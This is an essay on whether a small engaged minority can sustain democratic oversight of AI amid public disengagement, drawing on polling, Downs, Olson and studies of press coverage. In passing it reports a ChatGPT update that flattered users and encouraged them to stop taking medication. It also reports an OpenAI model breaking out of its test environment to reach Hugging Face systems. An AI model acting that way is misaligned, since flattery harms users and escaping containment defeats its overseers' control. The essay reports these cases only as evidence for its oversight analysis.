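# Can a Small Engaged Minority Keep Meaningful Oversight of AI When Most People Disengage?

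## What the question means, and how engaged the public is with AI governance now

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the public, directly or through people who act for it, monitors and corrects those who build, sell, use and regulate AI systems. Most people in democracies have some opinion about AI, but few follow what legislatures and agencies do about it, and hardly anyone takes part. The work falls to an engaged minority of campaigners, journalists, researchers, lawyers and company insiders. This minority also includes lobbyists, who follow the subject at least as closely as the others and often work for the companies being overseen. Political scientists have long asked how a democracy can control its officials when most citizens aren't paying attention. The problem is acute with AI because a handful of companies make technically difficult decisions quickly,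 and those decisions affect people who never read about them.

Engineers use "oversight" in a narrower sense, to mean a person supervising a running system, for instance by approving each step an AI program proposes. Political oversight means supervising people, including the executive who decides to release a model, the minister who buys one and the regulator who allows one onto the market.

### Who oversees whom

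Voters oversee legislators, whom they can vote out. Legislators oversee agencies through hearings, budgets and the statutes that set an agency's powers, and they bind companies directly by passing laws. Agencies inspect companies and can fine them. Courts can overrule both agencies and companies, but only after somebody sues. Auditors examine a company's systems or procedures, and that company often pays them. Journalists have no formal power over any of these groups, but they supply much of the information that all of them use.

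Each of these overseers needs oversight itself, ultimately from voters. Voter disengagement would therefore matter even if all of these bodies did their jobs well, because nobody would be left to notice if one stopped.

Oversight is meaningful when it passes four tests:

1. The overseers can find out what is done, and early enough for the knowledge to be of use.
2. They can force a reasoned answer. The company or official has to explain the decision, and a refusal costs something.
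3. They can change or stop a decision.
4. The people for whom they act can correct or replace them.

Real arrangements tend to pass some of these tests and fail others. A newspaper that obtains a company's internal safety report learns what the company is doing, but depends on others to demand an explanation or halt a product. A court can do both, but it has to wait for a plaintiff. An expert board with full access to a company's laboratories and a veto over its products would be a powerful overseer, but if it also chose its own successors, the public could do nothing about a bad board. An engaged minority could have the same problem if it became very good at discovering, questioning and blocking while answering to nobody.

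### Three ways of disengaging

People can stop paying attention, so that they no longer know what officials and companies are deciding. They can stop participating, so that they write no letters, sign no petitions and attend no hearings. Or they can become so hard to mobilise that even a scandal or a serious accident would not lead them to act or change their vote.

Following AI policy, acting on it, and being willing to vote over it do not have to go together. An engineer may read about AI policy every morning and never contact an official. A parent may sign a petition that a friend forwards and forget it by evening. Someone else may do neither for years, then vote against a legislator over one bad event. Officials have much more reason to be careful now if they think many voters are like this last person than if they believe nothing would rouse the public.

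The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation of public inattention in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In a simplified version, learning about a policy takes time and effort, which the voter values at C. Learning benefits the voter only if it changes their vote (with probability q) and that vote decides the election (with probability p), in which case they gain B, the value of the better policy. So it makes sense to learn only when p × q × B is greater than C. Suppose better AI rules would be worth $10,000 to someone who has a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Even if reading up on the subject were certain to change their vote, the expected gain would be a tenth of a cent.

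Economists call the result rational ignorance. It doesn't require stupidity or laziness, and it would persist even if everyone agreed that AI policy was enormously important, because p would still be tiny. The calculation differs for people who enjoy the subject or have a large private stake in it, such as the owners of a company whose product a rule would ban. It may also differ for some kinds of participation, since a letter to an agency may be one among a few hundred, while a vote is one among millions. Each letter should count for more as fewer people write, provided that officials read them.

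In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the survey answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, many of them moved back and forth almost as if at random, which suggested that they had no settled view and had made one up for the interviewer. Others gave steady answers, though usually on only a few subjects. Converse concluded that the public consists of many overlapping "issue publics", each attentive to its own issue. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist and political scientist, later found that people who call an issue personally important, usually a small group, hold steadier opinions on it and weigh it more when they judge candidates.

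If Converse and Krosnick are right, it is normal for most people to pay little attention to any one subject. A retired nurse who ignores every AI bill may follow hospital funding closely, in effect relying on strangers to watch AI while they rely on her to watch hospitals. This division of labor is reasonable as long as the issue public for AI is large enough to provide oversight and either resembles the people who rely on it or is accountable to them.

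### Nearly everyone wants rules, and few vote on them

As of late 2026, almost nobody takes part in AI governance, and many people pay little attention to it. Weaker evidence suggests that people are nonetheless ready to be mobilised. Public opinion leans heavily to one side. Much of the recent polling comes from the United States, which held congressional elections on 3 November 2026.

AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely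 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. In it, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, with 74% choosing "very important" and 17% "somewhat important". Support was nearly as high when a question mentioned a drawback. 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Gallup, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked people to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if progress slowed, and going as fast as possible with fewer rules. They chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%, with large majorities in both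 parties. But slower development is a fairly painless sacrifice for most households, and none of these questions mentioned a tax, a lost job or a withdrawn service.

AI carries much less weight when the same public votes. Political scientists call the weight a person gives an issue its salience, which is distinct from the side they favour. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported another AP-NORC poll, of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote. The figures were 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

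Even 35% is probably too high. Those five shares add up to 337%, so respondents could evidently name several issues, and the average person named more than three of the five. Other ways of asking produce smaller numbers. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on 10–12 October to state the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation drew 22% and the economy 12%. The published categories do not include AI, and "other" came to 2%, though a few people worried about AI and jobs may have been counted under the economy. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country and about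 three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

The issue public for AI in the United States is therefore somewhere between a few per cent and a third of adults, depending on how strictly one defines membership. If members must weigh AI above most other things when they vote, the lower end looks more likely. A few per cent of American adults is still several million people, far more than take part in any official process on AI.

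Americans are similarly more aware of AI than of who is doing what to govern it. In Boudreau's report, a majority said they used AI at least once a day. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 16% of registered voters offered no opinion on which party would do a better job on AI, compared with between 4% and 6% on each of the six other issues.

The opinions people did give were weakly held. Quinnipiac's voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC, which polled all adults at nearly the same time and counted "neither" as an answer, found that 23% trusted the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither party. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain a lead of thirteen points in one poll and two in the other. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and picked whichever answer came most easily, much as Converse's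 respondents did. People who do not follow a subject commonly adopt their party's position on it, but Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Evidence from outside the United States is older and thinner. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a survey from 2023, in which the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute questioned 24,000 people across 21 countries. About 73% of respondents understood what AI was, though they knew less about particular uses of it. Respondents favoured regulation of AI by the companies that develop it, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. It is hard to hold both views after much thought, which suggests that the American pattern of strong concern and loosely held opinions was not unique to the United States in 2023.

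### Who takes part

When governments ask the public about AI, almost nobody replies. Aaronson and Moreno examined three official consultations. Australia's industry department asked for views on "Supporting Responsible AI" from June to August 2023. Colombia's science ministry consulted on a national roadmap for the ethical adoption of AI in January and February 2024. In February and March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, asked about AI models with publicly downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, or roughly one for every 50,000 Australians, one for every million Americans and one for every 700,000 Colombians.

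The people who did reply were seldom a cross-section of the public. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents came from academia, 18 from the private sector and three from civil society organisations, and only one was classed as an ordinary individual. Of the 447 submissions that the Australian government published, individuals wrote 161, firms 106, research bodies 66, charities and other non-profits 65, and trade associations 30. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 American comments, but Aaronson and Moreno judged that these were mostly insiders with a stake in the dispute over open and closed models. A third of these individuals gave no name, and the anonymous ones leaned strongly towards openness.

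Officials were partly responsible for the low turnout. The NTIA announced its call for comments in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The call contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, left it out of the announcement, allowed just over a week for replies, and posted the call on social media five days before the deadline. One respondent complained that the document was hard to find. Australia made the most effort, with two months for submissions, an online town hall that drew 345 people, and eleven roundtables with about 200 participants in total. It received the most replies of the three countries, despite having the smallest population.

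Effort probably helps bring people in, but the Australian consultation also overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed welfare money back from recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to write in. With only three cases, we can't separate the effect of effort from that of the scandal.

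Whether the public got a reasoned answer depends on what officials did with the replies. Alan Davidson, who headed the NTIA, said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the agency had "listened to concerns" from the consultation, which still had six days to run. The agency's report that July did not show how the comments had shaped it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline for comments. The ministry said that citizens' contributions had improved the text, and told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had analysed them carefully, but the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. Australia's government published an interim response in January 2024 that matched concerns to measures and took up points from named submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia, and from one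 anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group, which operated until the end of September 2024, to design guardrails for AI.

Aaronson and Moreno rated all three countries at the same level on a scale adapted from the International Association for Public Participation, finding that each government informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but that none was responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, whose officials at least explained publicly how the comments had led to the expert group. The rating is hard to dispute for the United States and Colombia. People who wrote to the NTIA or the Colombian ministry could not find out whether their letters had made any difference, so they had no good reason to write again. By Downs's reasoning, each letter should have counted for more because there were so few, but that could happen only if officials paid attention to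 them.

Similar experiences are found outside AI. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its members and five candidate countries. *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that 31% of people in member countries felt confident that their political system lets people like them have a say in what government does, while 52% did not. Switzerland was the only country where a majority felt confident. The report also found that 32% thought the government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation if they took part in one. About 8% said they had done so in the past year, compared with 79% who reported voting in their last national election. That 8% is far larger than the share who took part in the AI consultations,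 but it covers consultations on every subject and at every level of government.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that rational ignorance fully explains disengagement. If the demands of taking part kept people away, they would be expected to complain mainly about time and money. About 21% mentioned lack of time and 19% lack of money, but 40% said that elected officials do not care what people like them want, the most common answer in all but two countries. Among those who had skipped a given activity, around three in ten said they had chosen not to take part. These people reported fewer gaps in their knowledge of government than the rest of the population, and more lack of interest. A defender of Downs can fairly reply that saying officials do not care amounts to saying that p is close to zero. The remedy would still differ, because cheaper and simpler consultations would lower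 C, while these respondents were mostly describing a failure by officials.

### Whether the rest could be roused

The premise of mass disengagement is weakest when engagement means readiness to be mobilised. In Quinnipiac's September poll of registered voters, 71% said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. This preference was easy to state, because the question did not make respondents weigh AI against petrol prices or health care, as an actual ballot does. But the answers do show which way most people would probably lean if something drew their attention to the subject.

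Changes over time are better evidence, and opinion has shifted a good deal. According to Boudreau, the share of Americans who name AI as a policy priority more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026, which means it started below 8%. Opinion had begun to shift earlier. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of American respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 19% were unsure. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that in January 2024, 47% leaned towards slowing development and 24% towards speeding it up. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted American companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The wording changed from poll to poll, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

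The priority people give AI and their opinion of it have not changed together. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good had risen by 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026. In September it was 53%. Expectations of harm had levelled off by then, while the priority people gave AI had doubled within nine months. Quinnipiac polled just after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may explain part of the rise. Another part probably comes from opposition to data centres near people's homes, and people who mobilise against a data centre will not necessarily do so over the testing of AI models.

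In the spring of 2026, few senior congressional aides expected AI to be a leading issue for voters in November. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living, while 6% named AI or data centres. Aides who left AI off their list had little reason to warn members of Congress about voters' views on it.

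## How an inattentive public can still restrain officials

The congressional aides whom Punchbowl News surveyed were predicting which issues voters would already have in mind in November. Legislators also have to consider what voters would object to if they heard about it. A June vote for a bill shielding AI companies from lawsuits might go unnoticed until October, when an opponent's advertisement mentions it beside a photograph of a constituent one of those companies harmed. If the legislator anticipates that advertisement and votes against the bill, voters who were paying no attention have restrained an official.

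### Anticipating voters who are not watching

The political scientist V. O. Key made this argument in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). He used "latent opinion" to mean views that people do not act on now, and may not have formed yet, but that officials expect to face if an issue gains public attention. Key thought working politicians worried more about latent opinion than about the opinions polls record.

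In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold describes how legislators take inattentive citizens into account when deciding on a bill. A legislator first asks which citizens already care about the bill, and then which others might come to care. Inattentive people are easier to rouse when the harm to them is large, arrives soon and also affects their neighbours, and when an "instigator", such as a rival candidate or a journalist, has a motive to point it out. The legislator then asks whether voters could trace the harm back to him or her. Voters can do this only if they can perceive the effect, a government action plausibly caused it, and the legislator visibly contributed, for example through a recorded vote. Finally, the legislator weighs the risk of being blamed against what party leaders, donors and organised groups want.

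Simplified, this calculation resembles the one Downs gave for voters. Let G be what an official gains from an unpopular decision, e the probability that somebody exposes it before the next election, r the probability that voters punish the official once they hear of it, and L the official's loss if they do. The official holds back when e × r × L is greater than G. Suppose a legislator values the seat at 100 and an industry's gratitude at 2. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure and a three-in-ten chance of punishment, the expected loss is 3, so the legislator votes against the industry. If exposure became half as likely, the expected loss would drop to 1.5 and the legislator would vote for the industry, even though voters' opinions had not changed.

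Unlike Downs's voter, the official has a whole career at stake, and so can take fairly small probabilities seriously. A public that makes no effort can therefore still have influence, as long as somebody keeps e above zero.

Officials can also lower e and r deliberately. Arnold described how congressional leaders hide responsibility by burying a provision in a huge bill, avoiding a recorded vote or leaving the painful choice to an agency. Officials also sometimes misjudge the public. In 1988 Congress added cover for catastrophic illness to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged better-off pensioners extra for it. The pensioners were so angry that Congress repealed most of the law the next year. It is much harder to observe officials anticipating public anger correctly, because an official who drops a bill out of fear looks the same from outside as one who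 never wanted it.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Agencies make too many decisions for legislators to follow, much as legislators make too many for voters to follow. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many scholars concluded that Congress had given up overseeing the bureaucracy. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress still oversaw agencies but preferred "fire-alarm" oversight to "police-patrol" oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, audits and field visits. In fire-alarm oversight, they give outsiders the means to watch the agency, such as advance notice of new rules, access to documents and the right to sue, and then wait for complaints.

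Patrols, in which legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative, waste time on agencies that are behaving well and miss violations because they examine only a sample. With fire alarms, legislators respond to complaints, so the people who complain do much of the work of finding problems, and a legislator who fixes a constituent's problem gets the credit. An empty hearing room may therefore mean that nobody has found anything to complain about. It may also mean that the people harmed don't know what happened to them, or have no organisation to complain for them.

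Procedures that let outsiders complain about an agency sometimes fail unless a legislator intervenes. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew a good deal about these procedures but far less about why individual legislators decide to intervene. Intervening uses up staff time and favours, while the benefit is shared by all the members who wanted the agency corrected, so each has a reason to leave the job to a colleague.

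Legislators must also be able to believe the complaint. In the model in *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), whether legislators keep control after delegating power depends on whether they can learn something true from the people who report to them. They can if the informant shares their goals, would be penalized for lying, or must make a real sacrifice to speak. Lupia and McCubbins disagreed both with scholars who equated delegation with abdication and with those who assumed that oversight would preserve control. An engineer who risks a job to report a fault is easier to believe than an AI company predicting that a safety rule will ruin it or a campaigner predicting disaster without the rule, because the company and the campaigner both have reasons to exaggerate.

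### Citizens who scan and news that rings

Michael Schudson, a historian and sociologist of the press, described voters in a similar way in *The Good Citizen* (1998). He thought it unreasonable to expect people to study every public question. His "monitorial citizen" is like a parent at a swimming pool who looks idle while chatting with other parents, but keeps an eye on the water and will jump in if a child is in trouble.

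Citizens mostly depend on the news to watch officials, unlike parents at a pool, who can see the water for themselves. In "A New Standard of News Quality" (2003), the political scientist John Zaller proposed judging journalism by whether it works as a burglar alarm. In his view, reporters need not give everyone a full account of public affairs every day, because most people would ignore it. They should cover the few matters that need attention in a loud and entertaining way, and keep quiet otherwise.

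In "The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing" (2003), the political communication scholar W. Lance Bennett replied that news organisations already raise plenty of alarms, many of them about scandals and crime scares that don't deserve it, while serious problems get little coverage. People who hear false alarms every week learn to ignore all alarms. In terms of the calculation above, the lack of coverage keeps e low and the constant alarms push r down. Zaller's standard describes how editors ought to behave, but Bennett objects that they have commercial reasons not to follow it. This is a serious difficulty for AI, since a chatbot's bizarre remark makes a better story than a gap in a testing procedure.

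### The public as a thermostat

Fire alarms are about particular abuses. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien asked how an inattentive public might steer the general direction of policy. In "The Public as Thermostat" (1995), he wrote the public's appetite for more of a policy as

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want and P is the amount they think they have. When government does more, P rises, and R falls if P* has stayed the same. Politicians who respond to R then ease off, much as a heating system switches off once a room is warm. Wlezien tested the idea on American survey questions about whether the government was spending too much or too little. After defence spending rose, fewer people asked for further increases.

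The public needs to notice only the direction and rough size of a change, and even that knowledge need not be common. If uninformed people answer more or less at random, their errors cancel out, and the few who noticed the change move the average. The errors will not cancel if something pushes them all one way, such as a large advertising campaign. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States with Britain and Canada and concluded that the feedback weakens where several levels of government share responsibility, because people cannot easily tell which level did what.

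The thermostat model fits AI policy poorly. Defence has a budget that goes up or down, while "the amount of AI regulation" is a mixture of state laws, federal orders and company promises that even specialists struggle to add up. California and New York both enacted AI safety laws between September 2025 and March 2026. If voters had noticed and been satisfied, demand for action should have eased, but the priority Americans gave AI rose sharply over roughly the same months. Perhaps few people had heard of the laws, or perhaps the amount of regulation people wanted (P*) rose faster than the amount they had (P), because the systems became more powerful and the warnings louder. The polls cannot distinguish these explanations, so a legislator could not tell from them whether to pass another law or publicise the last one.

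Because P is what people *think* they have, a weak law with a reassuring name can also lower demand for a strong one.

### What happens when the watchers leave

If exposure restrains officials, they should behave worse where fewer people can expose them. Researchers have tested this mostly with newspapers. Arnold (2004), in *Congress, the Press, and Political Accountability*, collected every story about members of Congress in samples of local papers over two years. But comparing members who get more coverage with those who get less cannot show whether coverage changes conduct, because energetic politicians attract reporters.

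Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, got around this by comparing congressional districts according to how well they matched newspaper markets. A newspaper has much more reason to cover a representative when nearly all its readers live in that representative's district than when they are spread over ten districts. Commerce shapes newspaper markets and politics shapes district lines, so how well the two match has little to do with how hard a representative works. Where the match was poor, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate the person. The representatives were less likely to appear as witnesses at congressional hearings or to vote against their party's line, and their districts received less federal money.

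Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the design to 49 American state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. State politics is a closer parallel to AI governance than Congress is, because few people follow it. To score each district between zero and one, Myers multiplied each newspaper's share of the district's newspaper sales by the share of the paper's readers who live there, then added up the results. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* has 81% of Milwaukee's market, but only 6% of its readers live in the city, so it contributes about 0.05. Madison's leading paper also has 81% of the city's market, but 24% of its readers live there, so it contributes about 0.19. Myers checked the score against nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers and found that papers wrote more about legislators whose districts held more of their readers.

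Better-covered legislators sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes, sat on more important committees and took positions closer to their district's median voter. Their constituents knew more about them but no more about Congress or state legislatures in general, so coverage had not turned them into keen followers of politics. Publicity seems to make legislators work harder, but it also increased the electoral advantage of sitting members.

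Neither study isolates the effect of anticipation, since voters in well-covered districts may also have elected better people. Officials must also have something to lose from exposure. Local television coverage appears to bring representatives' votes closer to their constituents' wishes only where seats are highly competitive, which makes sense if members in safe seats have little to fear from coverage.

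Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, measured how borrowing costs changed for American local governments after they lost the scrutiny of a local newspaper. In the three years after a newspaper closed, the yield on newly issued bonds rose by 5.5 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. For bonds repaid from a particular project's income, where officials have more room to misuse funds, it rose by 10.6 basis points. Ten basis points cost about $650,000 on an average $65 million issue, so 5.5 would cost roughly $360,000. That is a small sum for a county, but probably more than it would cost to employ several reporters for a year.

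A declining local economy could both kill a newspaper and raise borrowing costs, and Gao and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in several ways. Counties that lost a newspaper paid 7.3 basis points more to borrow than neighbouring counties of similar population that still had their own. Closures raised yields by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers and had no significant effect in counties with many. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers without directly affecting municipal bonds. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points.

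Officials' conduct after a closure is more revealing than the yields. Government wages grew by about $1.4 million in the median county, and the number of government employees rose by about four per thousand residents. Residents may have wanted more staff, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason why local governments more often refinanced bonds early in deals that almost always lose money, or sold bonds by private negotiation instead of competitive bidding. Some of the increase in borrowing costs came from lenders having less information rather than from misconduct or waste.

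Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between states with high and low internet use, which suggests that online sources had not replaced the reporters. They also describe a case in which local media played down pollution by DuPont, the chemical company that was by far the area's largest employer. Some large publishers now sell AI companies the right to use their articles. This doesn't prove that their coverage has softened, but as in the DuPont case, media that depend on a company may avoid criticizing it.

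### Four conditions, applied to AI

These arguments and studies imply that an inattentive public restrains officials only under certain conditions. Somebody outside the institution causing the harm must be able to see it and raise the alarm, or e is close to zero. It must also be possible to rouse the public, or r is close to zero. And because officials sometimes guess wrong, as Congress did over Medicare, someone must still be able to reverse the decision after the alarm is raised.

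#### Seeing the harm

Some AI failures are easy to see. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain that it flattered them. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this alarm worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or shocking posts. A fault that harmed only a few people, in ways that made dull posts, would not spread like that, which supports Bennett's side of the argument with Zaller.

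Often the victims cannot recognise the harm. If a bank's algorithm wrongly refuses loans to financially healthy Black applicants, each applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern appears only when somebody looks at the refusals together.

Dai and colleagues propose building an alarm for such cases. People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences to an administrator, who would pool the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern met some condition. Their model is VAERS, the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but if reports run well above the usual rate, officials investigate that vaccine. Existing databases of AI incidents, by contrast, mostly gather news stories about any AI system, so they contain what journalists have already noticed. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues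 knew of no public mechanism like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI.

Such a reporting system would let people who never follow AI policy contribute to oversight in a few minutes, when they have something to report. Its figures would need careful interpretation, because people choose whether to report, and nobody can say how common a fault is without knowing how many people use the product. A group with a grievance could also flood the system with reports. How much the public learns would depend largely on who runs it. A company collecting reports about its own chatbot could learn a great deal and tell the public nothing, whereas a hospital collecting them about its medical note-taking software, or a charity collecting them about a bank, would have less reason to withhold them.

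Governments have so far relied mainly on companies to report their own accidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovering them, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, also requires the state's emergency office to accept reports from the public, but only of critical safety incidents. Neither law would much help a loan applicant who received a suspicious refusal.

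#### Raising the alarm

Employees see many dangers before anyone outside the company can. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* notes that scholars of Congress have long counted whistleblowers among its fire alarms. Several AI company employees have resigned or signed open letters to warn the public, but speaking out can be expensive. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, the size of the risk made his warning more credible, though it must also have deterred some of his colleagues from speaking out.

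The United States has no single whistleblower law covering private companies. Most of its whistleblower statutes protect workers who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many of the most serious AI risks involve no lawbreaking. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. A federal statute protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only those from government employees.

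The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend a similar standard to AI workers. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and receive twice their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

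The amendment had not become law by mid-October. The full House had passed its defence bill by then, but only a committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, was still campaigning for Grassley's original bill.

State law fills part of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A fault that an engineer expected to injure twenty people would fall below that threshold. The law also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that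 critics had sought. A voter who heard only that California now protects AI whistleblowers would have had reason to stop asking for more, even though the protections are limited.

New York's general employment law is broader and does not require the worker to identify a law that was broken. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity may protect people better than a right to sue, because retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

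All these channels lead mainly to officials. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticizes American law for punishing workers who choose the wrong audience. The audience matters a good deal if officials are to be restrained by anticipating voters' reactions, because a report that stays in an attorney general's files cannot rouse voters, and an official who ignores it may never face consequences. The European Union's AI Act applies the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. That directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public interest, but it, too, covers only disclosures about breaches of the law.

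#### Rousing the public and reversing the decision

AI governance in the United States probably comes closest to meeting the condition that the public be ready to be roused. Large majorities already favour stricter rules, so an instigator would not have to change many minds. Tracing harm to an official is harder. Voters can identify the local council that votes on a data centre's permit. But when a company releases a poorly tested model, they would have to work out which legislator failed to require better tests, and many of them trust neither party on AI. The executives who decided to release the model are not elected. Public anger can still affect them through customers, courts or new legislation, but each of these routes adds a step at which the anger can fade.

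OpenAI could undo its flattering update within about a week because the model ran on the company's computers. If it had published the model's weights, users could have kept their copies, and the company could not have recalled them however angry the public was.

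## When a small organised group prevails over an indifferent majority: the models

Officials who are confident that most voters will never hear of a decision about AI can attend to the few people who are sure to, whether campaigners or company lobbyists. Since the 1940s, researchers in several fields have modelled how a small determined group fares against a large indifferent one. Their answers differ mainly because some assume that indifferent people vote at random, while others assume that they stay at home, believe advertisements, wait for somebody else to act or copy their neighbours.

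### Why companies organise and households do not

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often won't band together to pursue it, as many political scientists had assumed they would. Everyone who shares the interest enjoys the result whether or not they helped bring it about, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake.

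Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million households. Its benefits would total $2 billion and its costs $1 billion. If one company could buy a one-in-ten chance of defeating the rule for $10 million, its expected saving would be $20 million, so it would pay even if its four rivals contributed nothing. If a household's letter raised the rule's chances by one in a million, that household's expected gain would be two thousandths of a cent. Nearly all the organised pressure would therefore come from the companies, although the households have more at stake in total.

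Downs explained why the household would not know about the rule. Olson's argument is that it would do nothing even if it knew.

Olson thought that large groups could organise only with selective incentives, his term for rewards or penalties that reach individual members. A trade union may offer insurance or make membership a condition of employment, and can then lobby with the dues. The Writers Guild of America won limits on film studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023, but its members had joined it to bargain over pay and health cover. A charity that campaigns for AI safety has much less to offer its supporters, since they will benefit from any safety it achieves whether or not they donate.

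### Two thousand votes among a million

In "The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting" (1946), Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, worked out how much a committed group can achieve among indifferent voters. Uzunova (2021), in *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd*, argues that Penrose developed his measure of voting power to study much more than voting, including Cold War social problems.

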